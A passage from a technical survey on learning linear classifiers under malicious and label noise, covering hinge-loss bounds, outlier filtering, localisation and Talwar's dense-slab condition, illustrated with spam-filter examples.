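The bound assumes that no point is longer than 1. Larsen and Schalburg note that if points can have length up to R, γ becomes γ/R. A feature in large units, such as message size in bytes, can make R very large without helping to separate spam from ordinary mail. The length limit has to apply to fake points too, since longer points have more influence on the classifier.

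Dividing every point by its length does not change the true labels for a classifier through the origin. If the original points all have length at most 1, it cannot reduce the margin either. In the example with one feature, it raises the margin from 0.01 to 1 and lowers the error bound from 102% to 2%.

Normalising does not help if the honest points are long but lie almost parallel to the boundary. In Long and Servedio's example, suppose the honest copies of (0.05, 0) have a third coordinate, about 0.999 for half of them and about −0.999 for the other half. These copies have length 1, but the fakes at (1, 0) still make the first weight negative. At least half of the honest copies are therefore misclassified, whatever the third weight is.

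An offset also weakens the guarantee. Daniely and colleagues show that the factor 1 + 1/γ becomes 1 + 2/γ if the offset can be as large as the other weights combined. At η = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, this raises the bound from 11% to 21%.

The true margin is hard to measure on corrupted data, since fakes near the boundary can hide it. A small trusted sample can miss the honest points closest to the boundary, which makes the margin look too large. The assumed margin γ need not hold for every honest point. An honest point on the correct side but inside the margin adds at most 1 to the true classifier's loss. If 1% of honest examples are like this at γ = 0.1, the bound rises from 11% to 12%. Lowering γ to 0.05 to accommodate them would raise it to 21%. An honest point on the wrong side can add as much loss as a fake, so the user should count it as corrupted.

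If the limit on the length of w is too small, even the true classifier has a positive loss on clean points. With a true margin of 0.05 and a limit of 10 instead of 20, this loss can be 0.5 per point, which adds 50 percentage points to the bound. A limit that is too large is safer because the scaled true classifier still satisfies it, so the bound on the clean training error does not change and only the sampling term grows.

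Most support vector machine software adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the average loss instead of limiting ‖w‖, the length of w. The penalty for the scaled true classifier is λ/γ², which raises the error bound by λ/(γ²(1 − η)). When γ = 0.1, setting λ = 0.01 makes the bound useless, while λ = 0.0001 adds only one percentage point. But with λ = 0.0001 and η = 0.01, ‖w‖ can be as large as about 35 instead of 10, so the main part of the sampling term can be 3.5 times as large.

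After training, the user can replace the worst-case bound with one based on the number of mistakes the classifier actually makes. A classifier that makes M mistakes on the whole training set makes at most M on its clean part. If it gets 200 of 10,000 examples wrong and at most 1% are insertions, its error on the clean training points is at most 200/9,900, or about 2%, whatever the margin. A bound on its error on new clean examples must still include the sampling term.

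When the hinge loss fails badly, the training error is far above the noise rate. It is 22% in Long and Servedio's example, where η is 8%, and 99% in the example with one feature, where η is 1%. In both cases, the weight vector is also unusually short (1.4 against a limit of 20, and 1 against a limit of 100), and a large group of points has a loss just above 1. If the assumptions hold, the average training loss should be at most about η(1 + 1/γ). A higher value means that the noise rate, the margin or the scaling is not what the user assumed.

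## Learning near the decision boundary when the shape of the data is known

If a round cloud of data is centred on the true boundary, there is no margin, so the hinge-loss bound of about η/γ gives no guarantee. But a user who knows the cloud's shape can notice when inserted points distort it, and can work out where a nearly correct classifier will make mistakes.

Most theorems that use this knowledge assume isotropic log-concave data and a boundary through the origin. A user who knows the mean and covariance of the clean points, perhaps from a trusted unlabelled sample, can make the data isotropic by subtracting the mean and rescaling. Under these assumptions, a classifier's error is proportional to its angle from the true classifier, up to constant factors. For Gaussian data, the error is exactly the angle divided by 180°.

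### Removing points that pull together

For points spread evenly over the unit sphere, the simplest learner averages the vectors y x and uses the result as its weights. On clean data the sideways parts cancel and the average points along w*, but its length is only about 0.8/√d, or 0.008 with 10,000 features. Suppose 1% of the examples are copies of a single fake unit vector at right angles to w*. These copies add a sideways component of length 0.01, which turns the average by about 52° and gives an error of 29%. Kalai and colleagues proved that averaging tolerates malicious noise at a rate of order ε/√d. They raised the tolerable rate to about ε/d^(1/4) by first removing pairs of points that are suspiciously close together.

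Klivans, Long and Servedio (2009), in *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, exploited the fact that fakes pulling in the same direction raise the variance in that direction. Their algorithm for m examples on the sphere works as follows:

1. Find the direction w in which the sum of (w·x)² over the examples is largest. Principal component analysis does this efficiently.
2. If the sum is below 10m ln m/d, stop and average the vectors y x that remain.
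3. Otherwise, discard every example with (w·x)² of at least 10 ln m/d and go back to step 1.

Each pass through step 3 discards at least (4m ln m)/d fakes and at most 6d ln m honest examples. When d = 10,000 and m = d³, it discards thousands of fakes for every honest example.

Some fakes remain, but the limit on the variance also limits their combined effect. If they make up a fraction η of the data, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality they can move the average in any direction by at most √η · √(10 ln m/d). Both this bound and the length of the clean average shrink like 1/√d, so the dimension cancels except inside the logarithm. The resulting noise tolerance is of order ε²/log(d/ε).

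The constants are poor. With d = 10,000, m = d³ and ε = 0.1, this argument covers noise rates up to about 0.02%, while plain averaging tolerates about 0.26%. The filter's guarantee is better only with millions of features.

When data is log-concave but not symmetric, the average can point in the wrong direction even without fakes. Klivans and colleagues show that after outlier removal, the average still classifies somewhat better than a coin flip, and they use smooth boosting to turn it into an accurate classifier. Boosting can multiply the fakes' share of the weight by up to 1/ε, so the tolerance drops to order ε³/log²(d/ε). With ε = 0.01 and d = 10,000, ignoring constants, that is one fake in 190 million examples, compared with one in 140,000 for uniform data.

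### Learning in a narrowing band

*The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan and Long, 2013) raised the tolerance to order ε for all isotropic log-concave data. No learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

Their method, localisation, concentrates on the points near the current boundary. Suppose the current classifier u is at a small angle θ (in radians) from w*. On Gaussian data, about 98% of the points on which u and w* disagree lie within a distance 2θ of u's boundary. This band contains a fraction of about 1.6θ of the data. A new classifier that is wrong on 9% of the points in the band and stays within an angle θ of u therefore has about half of u's overall error. By repeating this step, the learner can reach an error of ε while only having to get the error in each band down to a fixed level.

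The algorithm works in rounds:

1. Start with a unit vector u less than 90° from w*. Either a random vector or its negative will do, so the learner can try both and test the results.
2. Draw new examples and keep those in the band |u·x| ≤ s.
3. Run soft outlier removal, which gives each point in the band a weight between 0 and 1.
4. Among the vectors w of length at most 1 and within a distance r of u, find one that minimises the weighted hinge loss max(0, 1 − y w·x/τ), where τ is a small fixed fraction of s.
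5. Scale this vector to length 1 and make it the new u. Halve s, r and τ, and go back to step 2.

About log₂(1/ε) rounds are enough. (Awasthi and colleagues shrink the band by a constant factor that may be larger than two.)

The table shows three rounds on Gaussian data, starting from a classifier with 8% error (an angle of 14.4°). The half-width s is 2θ, and the noise rate is 0.1%.

| Round | Error before | Half-width s | Clean data in the band | Largest share of fakes in the band | Error after |
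|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.50 | 38% | 0.26% | 4% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.25 | 20% | 0.50% | 2% |
| 3 | 2% | 0.13 | 10% | 0.99% | 1% |

The adversary can put all its fake examples in the band, so their share of the examples there nearly doubles each time the band's width halves. The learner must reach its target error ε while fakes are still a small minority in the band, so the tolerable noise rate is proportional to ε.

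### Why distant points lose their pull

Awasthi and colleagues note that a single round of hinge-loss minimisation on all the data tolerates noise only at a rate of order ε²/√d, because an adversary can place every fake point far out along w* with the wrong label. Localisation removes these points, since they lie outside the band.

A fake can still be far from the origin in a direction parallel to the boundary. With 10,000 features, honest points have length about 100, so a fake of that length does not look unusual. But the learner may now move w by at most r, which is about 0.06 in round 3. A point of length 100 at right angles to u therefore has a score w·x of at most about 6, compared with up to 100 without the restriction.

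Honest scores in this band are typically only about 0.1, so a score of 6 is still far too large. Rescaling the hinge loss by τ makes the honest scores large enough to affect the loss, but it magnifies the fake ones by the same factor. With only the band and the rescaled loss, the tolerance is about ε/√d. Removing the factor √d requires the outlier step.

### The soft outlier removal program

Given n points in the band, the program looks for a weight q(x) for each point such that

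0 ≤ q(x) ≤ 1 for every x,

Σ q(x) ≥ (1 − ξ)n, and

(1/n) Σ q(x)(w·x)² ≤ c(s² + r²) for every w that step 4 allows.

The second condition prevents the learner from discarding more than a small fraction ξ of the total weight. The third limits the variance only in directions close to u. Klivans and colleagues limited it in every direction, which permits much larger scores.

The program has a solution in which every honest point has a weight of 1 and every fake has a weight of 0. This solution meets the second condition as long as fakes make up at most a fraction ξ of the band. For the third condition, if the data is Gaussian, the part of w along u contributes at most s²/3 to the variance, because the band cuts off larger values, and the part at right angles to u contributes at most r². In round 3 the total is about 0.009, compared with 1 for the full data. Awasthi and colleagues prove a bound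 of the same form for every isotropic log-concave distribution, and with enough examples the honest sample satisfies it too.

Suppose that 1% of the points in the band are copies of the fake with length 100. Their squared scores are about 39, so at full weight they add 0.39 to the average, over 40 times as much as all the honest points together. If the limit is 0.018, twice the honest variance, any solution must reduce their average weight to below 5%. Because the program doesn't use labels, a fake among the honest points with the wrong label can keep its full weight, but its score is no larger than theirs.

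The third condition is an infinite set of conditions, one for each w. Each is linear in the weights, so the ellipsoid method can solve the program if the learner can check any proposed weights and find a condition they violate, if there is one. To do this, the learner finds the allowed w with the largest weighted variance, which means maximising a quadratic function over the intersection of two balls, a problem with a known polynomial-time solution. If this variance is within the limit, the weights satisfy all of these conditions, and otherwise they violate the one for that w.

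Any solution to the program is good enough, even if it differs from the ideal weights. If fakes make up a fraction η′ of the band, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits their contribution to the average of |w·x| to √η′ · √(c(s² + r²)). Since s, r and τ shrink together, dividing by τ leaves a constant times √η′, whatever the dimension or the width of the band. The same argument bounds the effect of the weight that the program mistakenly removes from clean points. The true classifier has a positive loss only on clean points within τ of its boundary, which are a small fraction of the band. Its total loss is therefore small, and so is the minimiser's. Each mistake has a loss of at least 1, so the minimiser makes few mistakes on clean points in the band.

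The theorem requires η < Cε, but Awasthi and colleagues do not compute C. With the Gaussian numbers above, these steps guarantee an error of 9% in the band only if at most about five in a million of its points are fake, which corresponds to a C of about 1/20,000. The 1% of fakes in round 3 far exceeds this level. The algorithm may well still work, since each step uses a worst-case bound, but this proof does not guarantee it.

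### Nasty noise

*Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* shows that Awasthi and colleagues' algorithm also tolerates nasty noise of order ε if the learner can draw a new batch of examples in each round. Deletion does little harm because the adversary has a limited budget, which at η = 0.1% lets it delete at most about 1% of the honest points in the round 3 band. Removing points also never increases the sum in the variance condition. The paper leaves open whether an efficient learner can achieve both this noise tolerance and a near-optimal sample size from a single batch.

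The algorithm in *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* needs only a single batch and reaches an error of order η on Gaussian data, even when the boundary does not pass through the origin. It starts by estimating the averages of y and y x, which determine a linear classifier on Gaussian data. To protect these averages, it repeatedly finds a direction with too much variance and discards points that lie too far out along it. This first stage gives a classifier with an error of order η√log(1/η).

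Localisation then removes the logarithm. The learner keeps each point with a probability chosen so that the honest points it keeps form a new, flatter Gaussian centred on the current boundary, and it estimates the averages again. Fake points may make up a larger share of this sample, but a small tilt of the boundary now also causes many more mistakes, so it is easier to detect. These two effects nearly cancel, and repeating the step brings the error down to order η. On other isotropic log-concave data, the algorithm's guarantee is only of order √η. At η = 0.1%, ignoring constants, that is an error of 3.2% instead of 0.1%.

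### Fewer examples and less computing time

The original analysis by Awasthi and colleagues required a number of examples that grew like d³. It used only the range of each (w·x)², from zero to its largest possible value, and the required sample size grew with the square of that range. Shen and Zhang later reduced d³ to d². *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* reduces it to about d/ε, close to what clean data requires, by applying a concentration inequality to the whole covariance matrix. The learner needs labels only for points in the bands. The number of labels grows like d and depends only logarithmically on 1/ε, which helps if labels are expensive.

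Running time was a bigger obstacle. The ellipsoid method adds one violated condition at a time and may need about d² steps, each requiring a slow search for the worst direction. Shen (2023), in *PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise in Nearly Linear Time*, replaces it with a method that tracks many suspicious directions together and gradually lowers the weight of points that extend far along them. The table follows Shen's comparison and omits constants and some logarithmic factors. The first three rows apply to uniform data, and the last two apply to any isotropic log-concave data.

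| Method | Noise tolerance | Examples m | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | ε/√d | d²/ε² | md |
| Averaging after removing close pairs | ε/d^(1/4) | d²/ε² | m²d |
| Variance filter, then averaging | ε²/log(d/ε) | d³/ε² | md³/log m |
| Localisation with the ellipsoid method | ε | d/ε | md⁴ log(1/ε) |
| Localisation with Shen's method | ε | d/ε | md log⁴(1/ε) |

With 10,000 features and ε = 0.01, the running time falls from about 5 × 10²² steps to 5 × 10¹², which an ordinary computer can run if the hidden factors are small.

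Shen also describes a shortcut for data that is exactly Gaussian. The average of √(π/2) · y x is then w*, so the learner can estimate w* with an existing fast algorithm for estimating a mean from corrupted data. This method tolerates noise of order ε/log(1/ε), slightly less than localisation does, and needs about d/ε² examples. It is much simpler to implement, but if the data is not Gaussian, the average may not point in the direction of w*.

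### Boundaries that miss the centre

Few real classification problems split the data in half. If 2.3% of mail is spam and the data is Gaussian, the boundary is two standard deviations from the centre. Adding a constant feature to absorb the offset does not help here, because that feature has zero variance and the data is then no longer isotropic.

The first difficulty is finding a starting point. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the true one. A boundary in that direction, at the correct distance from the centre, also cuts off 2.3% of the mail, but only 2.3% of that mail is spam. It misclassifies about 4.4% of all mail, nearly twice as much as a filter that lets everything through.

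Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan (2026), in *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise*, explain that points in the common class carry little information about the right direction because they look almost like a complete Gaussian cloud, while those in the rare class all lie in the thin tail beyond the boundary. If the rare class has probability p, averaging only the points with the rare label finds the direction from about d/p examples, while averaging all the data takes about d/p², or about 44 times as many when p = 2.3%. Their theorem covers random label errors that become less common away from the boundary, but not adversarial corruption. At that p, an adversary that inserts 0.1% of the data, all with the rare label, supplies about 4% of the points in the rare-label average and can place them anywhere.

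Two papers from October and November 2026 handle adversarial labels on log-concave data. *Robust Learning of Multi-Index Models under Logconcave Distributions via Weak Partial Learners* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2026) gives two algorithms, with error bounds that depend on OPT, the fraction of labels that the best linear classifier gets wrong. The first runs in polynomial time and reaches an error of OPT times a logarithmic factor, plus ε. The second replaces the logarithmic factor with a constant, but its running time grows slightly faster than any power of 1/ε. The best earlier guarantee from an efficient algorithm was an error of order √OPT, or about 10% when OPT is 1%.

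The method uses smooth boosting, which reweights the data and may concentrate the weight on an oddly shaped part of it. The algorithm therefore splits space into regions where the reweighted points have nearly the same mean and variance as the original data. In each region, a simple average gives a rule slightly better than random guessing, and boosting combines these rules.

*Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* (Zheng, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that returns a single linear classifier with error C · OPT + ε, for a constant C. Let p be the probability of the rare class. If the fraction of false labels is comparable to p, the algorithm can assign every point to the common class, for an error of p. Otherwise it uses the points with the rare label to find a region whose probability is a fixed multiple of p and in which both classes are common,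 then learns a classifier inside that region.

Restricting the data in this way can multiply the share of false labels by about 1/p. With η = 0.1% and p = 2.3%, the share can rise to about 4%. Zheng proves that if the learned classifier is accurate enough inside the region, it disagrees with the true classifier over all the data only about p times as often as it does inside the region. This factor of p cancels the 1/p, so the user can apply the classifier everywhere, including outside the region where the algorithm trained it.

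Both papers measure error against the labels as given. If an adversary flips at most a fraction η of them, OPT is at most η, and Zheng's bound on the clean error becomes (C + 1)η + ε. The adversary in both papers changes only labels, so their guarantees could cover dishonest labellers but not spammers who write the messages they report. If the adversary can also insert or replace points, *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* still guarantees an error of order η for Gaussian data and about √η for other log-concave data.

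### Yes-or-no features

Many spam filters record only whether each word occurs in a message. If presence and absence are coded as +1 and −1, each message is a corner of a hypercube, and the distribution is not log-concave. Localisation can then fail completely. If the label depends on a single feature, every point is at distance 1 from the boundary, so any narrower band is empty. If the label depends on the sum of two independent features that are equally likely to be +1 or −1, half of all points lie exactly on the boundary.

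*A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the first algorithm for uniform data on the hypercube that runs in time polynomial in both d and 1/ε with error bounded by a fixed power of the noise rate, plus ε. The main theorem covers adversarial label noise, and the paper extends it to nasty noise. The algorithm first identifies the features with the largest weights. Unless those weights alone nearly determine the label, it then treats the combined effect of the other features as roughly Gaussian.

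Chandrasekaran and colleagues' bound for label noise is of order η^(1/25) + ε. Ignoring the constant factor, a noise rate of 1% makes the first term 83%, which is worse than a coin flip, and reducing that term to 10% would require a noise rate of 10⁻²⁵. They say it may be possible to improve the exponent. As it stands, the theorem shows that polynomial-time learning is possible on such data but gives no useful bound at realistic noise rates.

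## Using the plain hinge loss when data has a margin and is densely clustered

If the data is known only to have a margin γ, minimising the hinge loss guarantees an error of about η/γ on clean data. Talwar proved that if the clean points also lie close together, the same method, with no filtering or reweighting, can achieve an error far below the noise rate η. Neither a margin nor a log-concave distribution is enough on its own to make this possible.

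The setting is otherwise the same, but n now counts all the training examples, including the ηn corrupted ones. The true classifier w* has length 1, and the learner's weight vector can have length at most 1/γ.

### Dense slabs

The extra condition concerns what Talwar calls pancakes, which are slabs of space that are thin in one direction and unlimited in all others. For a unit vector w, the signed score of an example is y w·x, so a spam message with w·x = 0.05 and an ordinary one with w·x = −0.05 have the same score. The pancake around an example contains every example whose signed score is within τ of that example's score. It is ρ-dense if it contains at least a fraction ρ of the clean data.

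Suppose ten clean examples have these signed scores in some direction:

0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.30.

With τ = 0.025, the slab around an example at 0.05 runs from 0.025 to 0.075 and contains six of the ten examples. The slabs around 0.02 and 0.09 contain three each. The example at 0.30 is alone in its slab, so at ρ = 0.25, nine of the ten examples have dense slabs.

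Data satisfies the dense pancake condition with parameters τ, ρ and β if, in every direction, all but a fraction β of clean examples have ρ-dense slabs. The exceptions may differ from one direction to another. In the list above, one example in ten is an exception, so β must be at least 0.1.

Tight clusters satisfy this condition. Suppose spam and ordinary mail each make up half of the data, and each forms a Gaussian cluster with a standard deviation of 1/√d in every direction. With 10,000 features, the standard deviation is 0.01, so a slab with τ = 0.025 extends 2.5 standard deviations to each side. If the slab is centred on a point 2.5 standard deviations from the centre of its cluster, measured across the slab, it contains half of that cluster. That is 25% of the data, without counting the other cluster. About 1.2% of points lie further out, so the condition holds with ρ = 0.25 and β =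 0.012.

Splitting the data into more clusters lowers the density, because in some directions a slab may contain points from only one cluster. Clusters with heavier tails than a Gaussian need thicker slabs. For general log-concave clusters, Shen proves the condition with τ = 8 ln(1/β)/√d, leaving out at most a fraction 2β of the points. With 10,000 features, leaving out at most 2% of the points requires τ = 0.37. Talwar's theorem needs τ to be at most γ/2, so the margin would have to be at least 0.74, which few data sets have.

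### The combined pull of corrupted points

Each corrupted point has only a limited pull on the weights, so what matters is how far many such pulls add up. The linear sum norm of a set of points x₁, …, x_m is the length of the longest vector of the form

a₁x₁ + … + a_m x_m, with every coefficient between −1 and 1.

Four copies of (1, 0) have a linear sum norm of 4. Two copies of (1, 0) and two of (0, 1) add up to (2, 2), so their linear sum norm is about 2.83. The points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) cancel in a plain sum, but a coefficient of −1 reverses one of them, so their linear sum norm is 2. The coefficients are needed because the adversary chooses the labels and the hinge loss may have a nonzero gradient at some corrupted points and a zero gradient at others.

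The linear sum norm can also be described more simply. Each direction has a total, which is the sum of how far each point extends along it either way, and the norm is the largest of these totals. For a million identical unit vectors, the norm is a million. For a million unit vectors spread evenly over the sphere in 10,000 dimensions, it is only around 1% of that, since each extends about 0.01 along any given direction.

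### Why the minimum cannot misclassify a point in a dense slab

Talwar's theorem says that if the clean data satisfies the dense pancake condition with τ ≤ γ/2, and if

(1 − η)ργn > 2 × (linear sum norm of the corrupted points),

then the minimiser of the hinge loss has an error of at most β on clean data.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the minimiser w misclassifies a clean point z, even though the slab around z in the direction of w is ρ-dense.

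1. Because z is on the wrong side, its signed distance from the learned boundary is at most zero. Every point in its slab then has a signed distance of at most γ/2. Since w has length at most 1/γ, their scores y w·x are at most 1/2, where the hinge loss still has slope −1.
2. Move w a small distance s in the direction of w*. The slab contains at least (1 − η)ρn clean training points, and the move raises the score of each by at least γs. Their total loss falls by at least (1 − η)ργn · s.
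3. The scores of all other clean points rise too, so their losses fall or stay at zero.
4. The total loss on the corrupted points rises by at most s times their linear sum norm.
5. Under the theorem's condition the fall is larger than the rise, so the move lowers the total loss. But w was supposed to be the minimum.

This argument can fail if w already has the maximum length 1/γ, because a step towards w* may make it too long. If w is at 90° or more to w*, the step does not lengthen w, and the argument still applies. Otherwise, the proof uses only the part of w* perpendicular to w, which turns w without lengthening it, to first order. Each clean point in the slab still gains at least √(γ² − τ²), or 0.87γ. Any clean points that lose score are outside the slab and more than γ from the learned boundary on the correct side, so their scores are above 1 and their loss stays at zero. The factor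 of 2 in the condition more than covers the reduction to 0.87γ.

Unlike the proof of the margin-only guarantee, this proof uses only the slopes of the losses at w, not their sizes, so w need not be the exact minimum. Talwar notes that if the condition holds with a little to spare, the guarantee applies to any w where the total loss is nearly flat, such as one that stochastic gradient descent might find on a smooth loss. The loss need not be convex, but it must never rise with the score, must have a slope of −1 or steeper up to a score of 1/2, and must be flat from 1 onwards. If its slope can be as steep as −L, the norm in the condition is multiplied by L.

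The slabs must be dense in the training sample in every direction at once, which takes a lot of data. Talwar shows that about (8/ρ) · d · ln(1 + 2/τ′) clean examples are enough to preserve at least half of the density if the slabs are thickened by τ′. With 10,000 features, ρ = 0.25 and τ′ = 0.0125, that is about 1.6 million examples. Randomly projecting the points onto about 1/γ² dimensions first can replace d with 1/γ² in this formula. The calculations below assume a sample large enough that the loss of density is negligible.

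### Inserted points and flipped labels

An adversary that inserts points can make them all identical. The linear sum norm of ηn copies of a unit vector is ηn, and the condition becomes

η < ργ/(2 + ργ).

With γ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.25, the limit on the noise rate is 0.62%. Just below it, the error on the two-cluster data above is at most 1.2%, while the margin-only guarantee gives a bound of about 13%. The limit is still proportional to the margin, which Shen attributes to the alignment of the fakes.

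The adversary gains little here by deleting clean examples. As Li observes, a slab with ρn clean examples keeps at least (ρ − η)n of them after ηn deletions. The limit falls only from 0.62% to 0.61% under nasty noise.

An adversary that can only flip labels must use the honest points, which are spread out. In a round cloud centred at the origin, a typical point extends only about 1/√d along any given direction. Flipping m labels then produces a linear sum norm of order m/√d instead of m, up to a logarithmic factor. That factor arises because the adversary can pick the points that extend furthest. If the margin γ is of order 1/√d or larger, the dimension cancels from the condition. Talwar proves that the hinge loss tolerates a constant fraction of flipped labels on a mixture of a few log-concave clusters near the origin, provided that γ is at least a constant times log(1/β)/√d.

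How large is that fraction when d = 10,000 and γ = 0.05? Putting a pull of 0.01 per flipped label into the condition suggests 38%, but this is too optimistic. Every honest point extends at least γ in the direction of w*, on the side that matches its true label. Once flipped, it pulls directly against w* with a strength of at least 0.05. The linear sum norm is therefore at least γηn, and the condition can hold only if

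η < ρ/(2 + ρ),

or 11% at ρ = 0.25. In the two-cluster example the limit is lower still. The centres must be well clear of the boundary, say at a distance of 0.1, so that almost no points fall inside the margin. Each flipped label then pulls with a strength of about 0.1, which reduces the limit to about 6%. The adversary can also flip labels within a single slab and so reduce its density to ρ − η, which brings the limit down to 5%. That is still eight times the limit for inserted points.

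The density ρ appears only in the analysis, so the user can choose it after training. A smaller ρ leaves fewer exceptional points but tolerates less corruption. For the two Gaussian clusters, with centres 0.1 from the boundary and γ = 0.05, the theorem gives these approximate limits:

| Density ρ | Error bound β | Inserted points, up to | Flipped labels, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2% | 0.62% | 5% |
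| 0.10 | 0.08% | 0.25% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 0.016% | 0.12% | 1% |

The advantage for flipped labels depends on where the origin is. Word counts are never negative, so all messages may have a large component in the same direction. If the cluster centres are 0.8 from the origin and an adversary flips labels of only one class, each flipped label gives a pull of about 0.8, and the limit at ρ = 0.25 drops from 5% to about 0.8%. Subtracting the average message from every point fixes much of this, and flipping labels doesn't change that average. The constant feature that absorbs an offset causes the same problem if it equals 1. Talwar instead sets it to about the distance of the cluster centres from the origin.

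### Errors below the noise rate

With 2% of labels flipped, the table gives an error bound of 0.08%. But on arbitrary data, and even on data with a margin, no deterministic learner can guarantee an error below the noise rate. The proof of that limit uses two scenarios that produce identical training data but have different true classifiers, which disagree on at most a fraction η/(1 − η) of clean mail. Li explains why such pairs are hard to find when the data has both a margin and log-concave clusters.

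A log-concave cluster fills a convex region, so the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the region. If the cluster had points on both sides of the true boundary, a line between them would cross the boundary inside the cluster. But a hard margin keeps the cluster out of a strip around the boundary. Each cluster therefore lies wholly on one side. (A Gaussian cluster extends indefinitely and cannot have a hard margin, but at five standard deviations from the strip's edge fewer than one point in a million is on the wrong side of it.)

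The same holds for any other classifier that has a margin on this data, so two candidates that disagree at all must disagree on at least one whole cluster. With K clusters of equal size, that is at least 1/K of the data. The adversary can hide the difference only if 1/K ≤ η/(1 − η), which means

K ≥ (1 − η)/η.

At η = 0.01 this takes 99 clusters, and at η = 0.1 it takes 9. With fewer clusters, the honest examples in any disputed cluster outnumber the fakes.

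With enough clusters, some error is again unavoidable. Li's construction can be drawn in two dimensions. Of 99 clusters, 98 lie in a disc of radius 0.1 around (0.3, 0.3), and the last lies in a disc of the same radius around (0.3, −0.3). The classifier with weights (1, 0) labels everything +1, while (0, 1) labels only the last cluster −1. Both have a margin of 0.2. With η = 0.01, the adversary can make the two labels equally common in the last cluster, whichever classifier is true. That cluster is 1/99 of the clean data, so every learner has an expected error of at least half of that, about 0.5%, in one of the two cases. The classifier (1, 1) achieves this bound because its boundary cuts the last disc in half.

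Li proves a lower bound of η/(2(1 − η)) on the error when the number of clusters is unrestricted. Blanc's randomised learner reaches the same error on arbitrary data, so the margin and the log-concave shape do not help in this worst case. Talwar's theorem does not apply to the example with 99 clusters, because slabs around the last cluster can have a density of only about 1%. At that density the theorem covers at most 0.5% flipped labels, half as many as the adversary flips.

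Having few clusters is not enough to make the hinge loss safe. With two clusters, 1% inserted points and enough data, empirical risk minimisation would label both clusters correctly. The hinge loss has no such guarantee at γ = 0.05, because 1% exceeds the limit of 0.62%.

### The limit on convex losses

Talwar's limit for inserted points is of order ργ and does not depend on the target error ε, whereas Long and Servedio's limit for methods that minimise a convex loss is of order εγ. The results are compatible because Long and Servedio's covers all data with a margin, including data with small isolated groups, which have a low density.

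In the example with γ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, an isolated group at about (0.05, 0) makes up 20% of honest points. In some directions, a slab around this group contains nothing else, so the theorem covers the group only if ρ is at most 0.2. At ρ = 0.2, every honest point has a dense slab, and the theorem guarantees zero error with up to 0.5% inserted points. Since 93 inserted points, or 1% of the sample, are enough to outweigh the group, the theorem's limit is within about a factor of two of the best possible on this data.

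For a smaller target error, their construction shrinks the isolated group to a 2ε share of the honest data. The density ρ must shrink with it, so the tolerance ργ is again of order εγ.

### Testing the conditions

Noise-tolerant learners generally give no guarantee when their assumptions about the data fail, as *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) points out. Checking density in every direction of a 10,000-dimensional space would be impractical, but Talwar notes that the proof uses only slabs in the direction of the learned w. After training, the user can compute the signed distance of each example in a clean validation set from the learned boundary, sort these distances, and count how many lie within γ/2 of each one. (For classifiers that use only a few features, *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Zeng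 and Shen, 2025) reduces the requirement in another way, by demanding dense slabs only for a restricted set of directions.)

A user with clean labelled data could also count the classifier's mistakes on it, which requires no assumptions about slabs. The density test is more useful on the corrupted training set. At most ηn of the examples in any slab are corrupted, so a slab that contains a share c of the training set has at least (c − η)n clean examples. If η is at most 1% and a slab contains 26% of the training set, the clean examples in the slab make up at least 25% of the training set.

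The linear sum norm of the corrupted points is harder to check, because nobody knows which points they are. It is at most ηn, and the limit for inserted points follows from this bound. Shen gives another bound, which the user can compute from the whole sample. Let λ be the maximum, over all unit vectors w, of the average of (w·x)² across the training points. Principal component analysis without centring computes λ. The linear sum norm of the corrupted points is then at most n√(ηλ), which improves on ηn when λ is smaller than η.

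This improvement is limited because the clean points alone make λ at least (1 − η)γ². With γ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.25, the second bound can certify a noise rate of at most about 1.5%, and only if λ is close to that minimum. In the two-cluster example, λ is about 0.01, so the bound does not help at the noise rates the theorem covers.

No test on the corrupted data can establish the margin or the noise rate, so the user has to get both from elsewhere, such as a trusted sample or a cap on how many reports each account may file. A few clean points inside the margin are acceptable. Talwar counts them as corrupted, so if they make up a share α of the clean data, the noise rate rises by about α and the error bound rises from β to α + β. But when the limit for inserted points is 0.62%, an α of 0.2% uses about a third of it.

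## Reducing the weight of suspicious points before minimising the hinge loss

When an adversary lines up inserted points so that their pulls on the classifier add up, the plain hinge loss tolerates only a noise rate proportional to the margin. But such points also raise the variance in their common direction, which the learner can measure. Shen uses this variance to give suspicious points less weight before minimising the hinge loss. The resulting method was the first efficient one whose tolerance for malicious noise does not shrink as the number of features grows or the target error falls. However, the proven tolerance is only about one corrupted example in four billion.

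### The procedure

The clean data must have a margin γ and come from k equally common log-concave clusters. Each cluster has a variance of at most 1/d in every direction, and its centre lies within a distance r of the origin. The user supplies γ, r and an upper bound η₀ on the noise rate. The learner then works as follows:

1. Draw n examples and discard every point longer than r + ln(9n/δ).
2. Set ξ = 2η₀ and σ̄² = 2(1/d + r²). For the N points that remain, find weights q(x) between 0 and 1 that add up to at least (1 − ξ)N and satisfy (1/N) Σ q(x)(w·x)² ≤ σ̄² for every unit vector w.
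3. Among all w of length at most 1/γ, find the one that minimises the weighted hinge loss, Σ q(x) max(0, 1 − y w·x).

The cut-off in step 1 comes from a tail bound for log-concave distributions. Clean points typically lie about 1 from the centre of their cluster, and with high probability none of the n points lies further from its centre than ln(9n/δ). With a billion examples and δ = 0.1, this bound is about 25, so the step removes only points with very large norms. The rest of the proof needs only that this step keeps the clean points.

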